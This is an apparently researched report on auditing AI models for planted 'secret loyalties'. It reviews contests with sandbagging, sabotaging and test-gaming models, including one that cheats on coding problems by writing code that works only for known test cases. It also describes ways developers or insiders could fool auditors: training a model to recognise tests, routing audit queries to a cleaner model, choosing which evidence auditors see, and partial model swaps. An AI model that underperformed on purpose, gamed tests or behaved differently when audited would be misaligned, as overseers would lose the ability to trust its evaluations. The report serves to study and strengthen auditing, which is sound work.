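A single investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Anthropic reports that interpretability and semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning instead of exact words, were key to winning the game. This is better evidence for deeper access than the four teams provided. However, the company had used the same game to develop the investigator, which may have inflated its results.

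Single investigators tended to fixate on their first ideas. Anthropic tripled the success rate to 42% by running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings, without giving them more access.

The replication is another reason to be careful with the 2025 results. Sheshadri and colleagues used a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and somewhat different training. After they trained the model to resist questioning, the two black-box techniques that had sometimes worked on the original model revealed almost nothing. But a sparse autoencoder showed one internal feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, which suggests the model contained evidence that questioning did not reveal. However, the feature also responded to text about chemistry and machine learning, and nobody ran a contest to see whether auditors would have recognised it as a clue.

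### The UK game on deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute in which the same auditors gained more access halfway through. They examined models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could, as a model might do to hide a dangerous ability from evaluators.

One team prepared five models. Unless the input contained a secret signal, Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak underperformed on a single set of hacking puzzles. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest. To mislead the auditors, the team also gave some of the models harmless odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

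The three or four auditors received the weights of all five models. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect activations, but they could not retrain the models or use gradients. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models on up to 16 correct worked answers. They did not learn their score between the phases. To win outright, they had to give each underperforming model at least a 90% chance of being guilty and each honest one at most 50%, with readable evidence for every accusation.

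| Model | Truth | Auditors' estimate after phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They would have got three right by calling every model honest. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates to meet the thresholds for winning, but it is still fairly clear that they tended to mistake honest models for dishonest ones.

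In the first phase the auditors relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They had also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes gave Cedar high scores across many tasks, more consistently than they did for any other model. The auditors didn't trust these scores, partly because double negatives also triggered the probes. They had access to the weights and probes that worked on Cedar, but they couldn't tell correct detections from false positives.

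In the second phase the auditors used their extra access to train each model they had time for on a single correct answer, and watched for a jump in its score. Cedar's scores jumped on several tasks, and the auditors changed their minds about it. The same test would probably have exposed Oak, whose score on the hacking puzzles rose by about 35 percentage points when the researchers tried it after the game. But the auditors ran out of time before they could set up training on those puzzles. They had trained Oak on other tasks, which didn't improve its puzzle scores, so they reversed their earlier, correct verdict and cleared it.

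The test also raised suspicion of an honest model, Baobab. Its score on a set of hard science questions rose by 10 points after training, so the auditors continued to believe it was underperforming.

Yew was a copy of the auditors' small trusted reference model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked bigger. The auditors found it suspicious because they expected a bigger model to do better. Comparing the two models' weights, one of the simplest uses of white-box access, would presumably have revealed the padding, but the contest excluded this by barring auditors from working out which public models the five came from.

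The auditors also had more total time by the end of the second phase, so access wasn't the only thing that changed. Still, extra time alone can't easily explain the new evidence about Cedar, which came directly from retraining. An auditor might not need the weights for that kind of test, since a developer could offer it through a fine-tuning interface. The test would be harder to use in a loyalty audit because it relies on tasks with correct answers, and a request for advice on a senator's bill doesn't have one.

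### AuditBench

*AuditBench* is a larger comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same AI investigator, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, for every audit. The investigator could always chat normally with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one other tool. It examined each of the 56 models 16 times per set-up, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

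The three most successful tools were black-box, and each included a helper model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Raw-text completion had the highest success rate, and the weakest of the three succeeded in 51.6% of runs. Without the helper, the same techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than the 35.5% for chat alone. The investigator could have written varied prompts itself, but it often didn't. In two thirds of the runs where it had raw-text completion without the helper, it never used the tool.

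None of the five white-box tools did as well as these three. One was a sparse autoencoder. Another, the logit lens, translates the model's unfinished computation into words. A third used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language. The last two steered the model by changing its activations, one towards honesty and the other towards confession.

How much the white-box tools helped also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

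| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools, average change from chat alone | Best black-box tool (raw-text completion with a helper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | Up 6.7 points | 86.6% success |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | Down 3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Roughly no change | Modest gain |
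| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points | Gain of at most 2.1 points |

On the hardest models (bottom row), nine of the twelve tools made the investigator less successful than it was with chat alone. Like the easier *AuditBench* models, the 2025 model had learned about its objective from documents.

A tool can make an auditor less successful by producing false leads. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. A tool can also produce a real clue that the investigator fails to understand. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder correctly identified features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code.

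Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They expect it may narrow as investigators become more capable. Haiku 4.5 was a fairly weak investigator.

White-box tools helped with some behaviours. Four of the models were hostile to AI regulation when they discussed particular laws. On one of these models, the investigator exposed the hostility in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle, but in 15 with two of the black-box tools with a helper. Black-box tools also did better on models that praised Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, where no white-box tool helped. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of many conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then knew what to test, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models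 with weaker training against confession.

That last case is encouraging for loyalty audits, because the model revealed its activation condition to an auditor who hadn't guessed it.

*AuditBench* compared tools, and an auditor who has the weights can use all of the black-box ones too, so these results are a weak reason for a developer to withhold the weights. None of the tools searched the training data or compared a model with an earlier checkpoint. The results are good evidence that current interpretability tools add little for an AI auditor of this kind, but we can infer little from them about what a skilled person could do with all the evidence at once.

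### When questioning is enough

Black-box methods work well when a model's hidden behavior shows up in ordinary conversation. By chatting with the *AuditBench* models, the investigator reliably found those that flattered users or tried to form an emotional bond, but it often saw no sign of a model's secret loyalty, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

*Pando* (2026) tested this more directly by varying how truthfully models explained themselves. An AI agent saw ten questions with the model's answers, sometimes along with the output of a white-box tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. When the model explained its decisions truthfully, questioning it did at least as well as every white-box method. When the model gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input affected the result, stood out among the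 white-box methods. A model with a secret loyalty belongs in the second group because, by definition, it conceals that loyalty.

*Pando* also warns that a white-box tool can appear useful only because it leads the auditor to question the model better. A fair comparison has to give the black-box auditor the same number of questions and the same answers.

A contest at Anthropic tested how well an experienced researcher could identify saboteurs using transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade an audit. The researcher had two hours to pick them out from a group that also contained two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, though the account is unclear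 on whether that was the total or the number for each model.

 The researcher classified all five correctly.

The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they meant to sabotage Anthropic, but it got lost among thousands of pages of milder misbehaviour. The researcher had the same access as the software, but used his own judgment to find the evidence, by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

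### What the contests leave out

Most of these models were not loyal to anyone. The 2025 model tried to please reward models, the British ones hid their abilities, and the saboteur models at Anthropic had a victim but no beneficiary. The main exception is the *AuditBench* behaviour called Secret Loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which accounts for 4 of the 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues used it as one of six behaviours while developing their tools, so the tools may work better on it than on an unfamiliar loyalty. Lamerton and Roger gave their models a named principal but did not test white-box methods.

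A hidden loyalty has a principal, the person or group it serves, which could make the auditor's job easier or harder. The auditor can swap names in prompts and compare the answers, a method that doesn't help against a model that simply underperforms. But a loyalty that activates only for one politician's extreme supporters leaves far fewer traces in ordinary use than the 2025 model did, because that model showed odd habits throughout its everyday answers.

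*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on planted behaviours can vary a great deal with how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The dependence on training matters a lot for secret loyalties, because an auditor won't know which training method the attacker chose. Whether the results carry over to natural behaviours matters less, since secret loyalties are also planted on purpose.

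The contests also limited what the attackers could do. Taylor and colleagues did not let the team that built the models train them against methods that read activations. Earlier work had shown that such training can defeat these methods, and an insider at a developer would not have to follow this rule.

The organisers wanted a fair test, so they gave the auditors the real models, and the real training data where the contest included it. A developer with something to hide could delete the revealing documents before sharing the data, or supply weights from before the tampering. Given those files, the teams that won in 2025 might have found nothing. A future contest could measure the effect of this by letting the team that plants the loyalty also choose which files the auditors receive.

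## What must be true for a clean audit to mean a clean model

Suppose auditors examine a model and report that they found no secret loyalty. A ministry that uses the model can conclude that there isn't one only if six premises are true. The table lists each premise, along with the people inside the company who could make it false.

| Premise | Who could make it false | Could an insider do it alone? |
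|---|---|---|
| 1. The auditors examined the model that customers use | Staff who release models or run the audit endpoint, and executives who give them orders | Yes, if one person can change what the production service runs |
| 2. The model behaves the same for auditors as for everyone else | Staff who train the model or run the software that handles auditors' requests | Yes |
| 3. The records are complete and unaltered | Anyone who can edit or delete them, and managers who decide what to keep | Partly, because colleagues and backup systems may have other copies |
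| 4. The auditors could look where they wished | Executives, lawyers and security staff who set the terms | Rarely, unless the insider handles the auditors' requests |
| 5. The auditors' methods would have found a loyalty | Anyone who trains the model and knows those methods, and executives who limit the auditors' time | Yes |
| 6. The auditors were free to report it | Executives and lawyers who negotiate the contract | Rarely |

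An insider working alone can tamper with the model and some of its records, but seldom decides what auditors may inspect or publish. The company's leaders can make all six premises false, and they can do much of this through decisions that look like ordinary business, such as setting a tight deadline or requiring a broad confidentiality clause.

The second premise can fail in two ways. An insider could train the model to recognise tests, and would then not need to do anything during the audit. Someone could also change the software to send auditors' requests to a cleaner model, but they would have to keep that arrangement running, and colleagues might notice the code.

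These premises can also fail when nobody means any harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes one such mistake, portfolio blindness. Developers run many models at once, including previews for partners and versions tuned for particular customers, so auditors may examine the best-behaved one and miss a worse one. The ministry may be using a version that no auditor has seen. Another mistake, configuration drift, happens when the weights stay the same but the developer changes the system prompt, the filters, the search sources or the rules that decide which model answers a question. Statistical and hardware checks can help establish that two models are the same, but they don't cover changes the developer makes later, such as adding a search tool.

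### Putting numbers on a clean result

Suppose 100 of 2,000 models have a secret loyalty. (Nobody knows the real share, and 5% is only for illustration.) The auditors catch 90% of the loyalties they have a chance to see, and they never accuse an honest model.

If all the other premises are true, the auditors catch 90 loyal models and miss 10. Since 1,910 models pass, a model that passes has a 10 in 1,910 chance of being loyal. That is about 0.5%, roughly a tenth of the probability before the audit.

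Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the evidence the auditors see contains the loyalty. They catch 45 loyal models and miss 55. A total of 1,955 models pass, and each has about a 2.8% chance of being loyal.

Finally, suppose that whoever planted each loyalty also chooses what evidence the auditors see, and picks evidence that hides it. All 100 loyal models pass, along with the 1,900 honest ones, so a model that passes still has a 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty, the same as before the audit.

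In general, let $\pi$ be the probability of a loyalty before the audit, $q$ the chance that the evidence contains the loyalty if there is one, and $d$ the chance that the auditors then detect it. If they never raise false alarms,

$$P(\text{loyal} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1 - qd)}{\pi(1 - qd) + (1 - \pi)}.$$

The auditors' skill and the quality of the evidence enter the calculation only as their product, $qd$, so auditors can't find a loyalty that doesn't show up in the evidence, however skilled they are.

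$q$ can be as low as 50% even when each premise is likely to be true. Suppose a failure of any of the first four premises is enough to hide the loyalty. If each premise has an 84% chance of being true when there is a loyalty, and they fail independently, then all four are true only about half the time ($0.84^4 \approx 0.5$). They probably don't fail independently, because a person who can break one can often break another.

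The 90% detection rate is well above the 58% of runs in which the best set-up in *AuditBench* succeeded. At 58%, a clean result would lower the probability only to 2.2%, even with perfect evidence. Lamerton and Roger's black-box auditors found nothing when they didn't know the principal, so a clean result from them would have left the probability close to 5%.

The assumption of no false alarms matters much less for a clean result. If the auditors wrongly accused a tenth of the honest models, the first figure would rise only from 0.52% to 0.58%. An accusation would be much less reliable, though, because the auditors would accuse 190 honest models along with the 90 loyal ones.

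### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download. Meta also advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The score belonged to a different version. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, did attribute it to "an experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta's materials described that version as "optimized for conversationality". Many readers missed the small print, including Willison, who told The Verge that he couldn't use the model that had earned the high score.

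A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena. She said Meta had now released its open version for developers to customise. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users reported to software that still needed to be stabilised.

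The Verge noted that Meta had not broken any explicit rule. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena replied that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. LMArena also released more than 2,000 head-to-head results, promised to add the public version to the ranking and said it was changing its policies. The public version came 32nd, according to an update to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, which cautioned that differences in score are often marginal.

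Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports these remarks, which came from an interview harshly critical of Meta.

Nobody has suggested that either version of Maverick had a hidden loyalty. Meta wanted a high score, and it disclosed the difference between the versions, though not very prominently. LMArena could measure how much the difference mattered because Meta had published the weights of the released version. If a developer swaps versions of a closed model without disclosing it, outsiders don't have the weights to check for a difference.

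### Choosing which model to submit

Meta had also tested many versions before the launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private Meta variants on LMArena in one month. They found that the site let a few favoured companies test variants privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. They acknowledge that most of their team worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

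A score is weaker evidence if the developer picked it from the scores of an unknown number of variants. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study what an outsider can still conclude from the winning score alone, without knowing how many variants lost or how similar they were. For each assumed degree of similarity, they therefore calculate how many hidden variants there could be before the score no longer supports a claim, rather than trying to correct the score itself.

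An audit has the same problem if an attacker can run the auditors' tests in private. Say the tests miss a loyal model 10% of the time. The attacker makes $k$ loyal variants and submits one that passes. If the variants pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.9^k,$$

which is 41% for 5 variants and 94% for 27. Variants of one model usually resemble each other, so the true chance is lower. In the examples that Yang and Chen work through, 27 related variants inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. If roughly the same discount applied to audits, which nobody has tested, the attacker's chance would be between 41% and 86%.

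The 90% detection rate that auditors measure in their own trials may not apply to the model they receive unless they keep some tests secret until the developer has committed to a final version.

### Accurate documents and prepared interviews

A developer can also mislead auditors with documents that are all accurate. Suppose a company has 40 internal test reports, three of which mention that the model is oddly generous to one senator. The auditors get to read ten. If they draw the ten at random from a complete list, the chance that they miss all three is

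$$\frac{30}{40} \times \frac{29}{39} \times \frac{28}{38} \approx 41\%.$$

If the person who planted the loyalty picks the ten reports, the auditors are certain to miss all three. Reading 20 reports instead of ten lowers the chance of missing all three to about 12% when the auditors choose at random, but makes no difference when the culprit chooses. The auditors gain more from choosing the reports themselves than from reading more of them, provided the list is complete.

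Much selection of evidence is unintentional. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that it is easy to audit what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. A company will tend to hand over its finished reports, because they are tidy and already approved. But an engineer who thinks the model oddly favors a senator may have mentioned it only in a message to a colleague. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors find out how staff produce documents and what incentives the writers had. A report by a team that needed the model to launch on schedule deserves a closer reading than one by a team with nothing at stake.

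Interviews can fill some of these gaps, but employees who have all had the same briefing tend to give the same account, and an employee may be less frank with a manager or company lawyer in the room. Companies do have good reasons to brief staff before interviews, since employees may be nervous and need to know what is confidential.

An insider who acts alone doesn't need to coach colleagues on what to tell the auditor, because they don't know about the loyalty. If ten honest engineers say they know of no loyalty, the auditor learns only that those ten weren't involved. Specific questions about people's own work are more useful, because the auditor can compare the answers with the records. For example, an engineer can say who started a particular training run and why someone restarted it two days later.

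It also matters which staff the auditors interview. The kind of audit that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends leading companies adopt soon includes interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties would also want to interview the engineers who train the model, and to choose them from a full staff list.

If honest developers often refuse auditors' requests, a developer with a loyalty to hide can refuse too without attracting much suspicion. Suppose 80% of developers with a hidden loyalty would refuse to share their fine-tuning data, and 60% of honest developers would also refuse, to protect trade secrets. A refusal would then raise the probability of a hidden loyalty from 5% to only 6.6%. If just 10% of honest developers refused, a refusal would raise it from 5% to about 30%.

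### If most developers are honest

Most developers probably have no loyalty to hide, so auditors can usually take the evidence at face value. The example already allows for this, because 95% of its models are honest. Someone who trusts developers more can start from a 1% chance of a hidden loyalty instead of 5%. But if the guilty party chooses the evidence, a clean audit leaves that chance at 1%. The ministry is then relying entirely on its trust in developers, which it could have done without paying for an audit.

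A better version of the objection is that even when a model has a loyalty, the people who control the evidence usually didn't plant it. Suppose that outsiders or junior insiders with no control over the evidence planted 80 of the 100 loyalties, and people with full control planted the other 20. With 90% detection, the auditors catch 72 of the 80 and none of the 20. Of the 1,928 models that pass, 28 have a loyalty, or about 1.5%.

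The audit has therefore removed more than two thirds of the risk, which makes it worthwhile. Any loyalty that remains was probably planted by someone who controlled the evidence. Such people accounted for 20% of the loyalties before the audit, but they account for 71% (20 out of 28) among the models that pass. Even perfect detection would leave those 20 among 1,920 passing models, or about 1%. The rate can fall below that only if those people no longer choose what evidence the auditors see.

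How well an audit protects against a lone insider depends on the company's own security. In his research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson describes three situations, which he calls Plans A, B and C. Under Plan A, the company prevents anyone from replacing a widely used model or its prompt, audits the model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Plan B is the same but without the record. Under Plan C, the company has only the audit, and Davidson suspects that the leading companies are now in this situation.

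Davidson thinks an insider's easiest route under Plan C would probably be to replace the audited model with one that nobody has audited. He would put only about 5% of additional research effort into Plan C, because better detection methods can't help when the auditors have examined the wrong model. If a company blocks such swaps, the insider has to hide the loyalty from the auditors, and the other controls make that harder. Honest leaders can help by giving auditors records that the insider can't edit and access to colleagues whom the insider doesn't manage.

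Accidental loyalties are the easiest case because nobody is trying to hide them. If Grok 4 deferred to Musk by accident, xAI would have had little reason to doctor its training data before an audit, and an auditor might have found the source of the behavior in that data. The auditor's main concerns would be drift, missing logs and tests that didn't cover the right questions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* says the audits it recommends for the leading companies should catch negligence and cherry-picked test results, but these audits assume that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. It also says auditors should state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings should expire when those assumptions stop being true. For a loyalty audit, one of the most useful things to state would be who chose the evidence.

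## Anonymous sampling and developer-provided endpoints

An outsider who buys the product like any other customer can partly check whether auditors and customers get the same model and behaviour.

An auditor can reach a closed model through an ordinary account or through an audit endpoint, a connection the developer sets up for the audit.

| | Audit endpoint | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor can get | Whatever the developer agrees to, such as token probabilities, full reasoning text or a version without filters | What customers get, usually only text |
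| Who seems to be asking | The auditor | A customer, unless the questions or payment details reveal the auditor |
| Which model answers | The one the developer connected | The one serving that account at that moment |
| Easiest way to cheat | Connect a cleaner model | Recognise the auditor's questions and answer those with a cleaner model |

Even an honest developer's products can differ from one another. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search products cite for mental health questions, warns that outsiders cannot confirm that a developer's programming interface runs the same model as its free consumer product. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that the programming interfaces and the consumer products displayed different sources. An auditor who wants to know what ministry staff see therefore has to use the same product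 they do.

Anonymous sampling and developer-provided endpoints are most useful together, because the auditor can send the same questions through both and look for differences. Engineers once did something similar with diesel cars, comparing their emissions in the lab and on the road.

### Volkswagen's cars on the road

Volkswagen installed software in some of its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency's routine tests had not revealed the problem.

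A team at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing three cars both in a laboratory and on the road, according to a timeline from the university's emissions centre (CAFEE, 2019). The group that commissioned the work hoped to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly. In *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, California's air regulator, CARB, credits the team's analysis with raising the questions that led to the software's discovery.

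Testing the cars in the laboratory was like querying a model through an audit endpoint, and testing them on the road was like using an ordinary account. It took both results to show that the cars behaved differently in tests. The team tested the cars in spring 2013 and reported in May 2014, but Volkswagen's engineers didn't admit to the software until September 2015. A developer might replace a language model several times in such a period, so an auditor should save the model's answers and their dates.

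Auditing a closed language model is harder in one respect than testing a car. Engineers testing a car have the whole vehicle and can drive it anywhere with their own instruments attached. A closed model runs on the developer's machines, where software can read every question before choosing which model answers it.

Meta's handling of Japanese regulators, who were searching its public ad library for scams, is a closer parallel for that problem. Malay Mail's *'Not findable'* (2026) reports, based on internal documents obtained by Reuters, that Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find such ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. This removed some real scams, but it also made the regulators' results look cleaner than they otherwise would have. An insider who logs an auditor's questions could do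 much the same with the senators named in them.

### Model Equality Testing

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor comparing two sets of answers has to decide whether they could have come from the same model. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem, and Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) built a test for it in *Model Equality Testing*.

Their test measures how much more the answers within each set resemble each other than they resemble the answers in the other set. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two sources of answers, and let $k(y, y')$ count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

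$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

Suppose each answer is a single word, either "yes" or "no". The audit endpoint returns "yes" 90% of the time, while ordinary accounts get "yes" 60% of the time. Two answers from the endpoint match 82% of the time, two from ordinary accounts 52%, and one from each 58%. The distance is $0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18$. It would be zero if both sources returned "yes" equally often.

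With real samples the result is rarely exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance chance could produce. One way to find out is to shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the auditor rejects the idea that the sources are the same.

In simulations with 20 to 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included compressing the weights to save money and adding a hidden watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, all serving versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. It flagged 11 of them as different from the weights Meta had published, and each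 audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

The 11 endpoints were much more likely flagged because of compressed weights or different software than because of hidden loyalties, for which there is no evidence here. A flag only gives the auditor a reason to ask the company what it changed.

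Gao and colleagues could use Meta's published weights as their reference, which an auditor of a closed model can't do. But the test needs only two sets of answers, so the auditor can take one from the audit endpoint and the other from ordinary accounts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made a similar comparison between official services and unofficial ones that claimed to offer the same models. One unofficial provider's GPT-5 gave answers that were statistically different from those of the official version. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a provider is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

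The auditor also has to match the system prompt, the length limit and the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Otherwise the test may detect a harmless difference in settings. The auditor therefore has good reason to ask for the production system prompt and use it at the endpoint.

In one simulation, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, then asked the original and fine-tuned versions to continue passages from Wikipedia. The test distinguished them more than half the time, even though the passages were unrelated to code. If someone replaces the audited model with a loyal copy, the extra training may therefore leave detectable differences even in answers unrelated to the principal. But Lamerton and Roger trained their loyal models with a penalty that kept ordinary answers close to the original's, and an attacker could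 use the same penalty to make a swap harder to detect.

### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can also make a swap harder to notice by swapping the model for only some answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from a compressed copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, Model Equality Testing detected the swap about 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

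They also describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. An auditor who uses a public set of questions could then get a perfect match while customers get a different model. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much. When the researchers told three other models in a system prompt that they were Llama, the models usually said they were.

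Token probabilities are a stronger signal because even small changes to the weights alter them. However, Cai and colleagues found that the same weights gave slightly different probabilities on different chips and software, so the auditor has to allow for some variation. A provider that recognises an audit can also return genuine probabilities for the auditor's requests.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for a small share of foreign answers using only text. The auditor runs the claimed model's weights and calculates how surprising each token of an answer is to that model. If $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that the model would expect there, the score for an answer is

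$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

An honest provider may use an unusual temperature, which shifts all the scores together. So the method first finds the temperature that best centres the scores for the whole batch, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many such answers suggest that another model wrote some of the text.

With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints less than 7% of the time. In the company's own comparison, a version of Model Equality Testing adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings detected nothing. But the new method failed completely in one realistic case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. A copy of the audited model with a hidden loyalty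 might be at least as similar to the original as that previous release was to its successor.

The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so for a closed model it works only if the developer gives the auditor white-box access. With that access, the auditor could score answers that other people collected anonymously, without telling the developer which accounts the answers came from.

### How many accounts, and whose?

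Suppose the developer gives 1% of accounts a different model, chosen at random, and that the auditor's test always recognises it. The chance that $n$ anonymous accounts include at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

which is 63% for 100 accounts and 95% for 300. If the test recognises the other model only half the time, 300 accounts give a 78% chance.

A test that wrongly flags 5% of accounts with the usual model would raise about 15 false alarms among the 300 accounts, and would also flag the three or so that have a different model. The auditor can retest the flagged accounts with new questions, which should leave fewer than one false alarm on average.

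This calculation assumes that an affected account always gets the other model. If the developer instead sends 1% of every account's requests to it, opening more accounts doesn't help much, because each account would get the other model too rarely for any of these tests to detect it reliably.

Random accounts also fail if only officials get the loyal model. None of the auditor's new accounts will belong to an official, whether there are 300 or 30,000. Even borrowing existing accounts at random would rarely work. If 2,000 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to officials, a random sample of 300 has about a 6% chance of including an official's account.

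The auditor needs help from the people who might be targets. If every official gets the loyal model, one official who agrees to run the auditor's questions is enough. If one official in ten gets it, 29 volunteers give a 95% chance of including at least one who does. The volunteers should ask the questions from their usual devices, mixed in with their normal work, since which model they get might depend on the network or on what the account has asked before.

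### Audits of a platform that can adapt

Several computer scientists have studied how much an auditor can learn from a company that changes its answers during an audit. They mostly consider systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and auditors checking whether those systems treat two groups equally. Their results still apply in part to a developer that hides a loyalty in its model.

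If an auditor's only evidence comes from the audit interface, the auditor can't detect manipulation that produces acceptable answers, because acceptable answers are all the auditor sees. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* and recommend comparing the interface with a second source that the company doesn't control. Researchers did this during the 2024 European elections and found that data from TikTok's official interface for researchers differed from what the public saw.

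The second source doesn't have to match the first perfectly. Say the auditor's method of matching records from the two sources is right 94.2% of the time, as in the team's experiment. If the company is honest, 5.8% of the comparisons will disagree by mistake. If it has changed a tenth of its answers, the expected share of disagreements is

$$0.1 \times 0.942 + 0.9 \times 0.058 \approx 14.6\%.$$

Over 127 comparisons, that is about 19 disagreements instead of seven. But the auditor needs an estimate of the normal error rate that does not come from the company. The team proves that a company which can influence the estimate can make the extra disagreements look like ordinary mistakes. In a loyalty audit, a developer might say that ordinary accounts get different answers from the audit endpoint because of personalisation. The auditor would then need an independent estimate of how much personalisation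 changes the answers.

Prior knowledge can replace some of this second source. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the auditor has some idea of how an honest system would answer. If the company knows what the auditor expects, it can choose acceptable answers that match those expectations, so public knowledge gives the auditor no protection. A private set of questions with known answers protects the auditor better, because a company that alters its answers to look fair will get more of these questions wrong. The auditor can accuse the company if it makes more mistakes than an honest system would.

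In the experiments, private data stopped all the cheating on only one task, deciding whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling. Honest systems make few mistakes on that task, so extra mistakes are easy to notice. On the other tasks, the company could still hide some unfairness when the auditor had 5,000 examples. Writing a briefing on a senator's bill is more like these tasks, since honest models can write very different briefings. For a loyalty audit, it would be better to have a private collection of answers that customers received before anyone announced the audit. The auditor could ask the endpoint the same questions and compare the answers.

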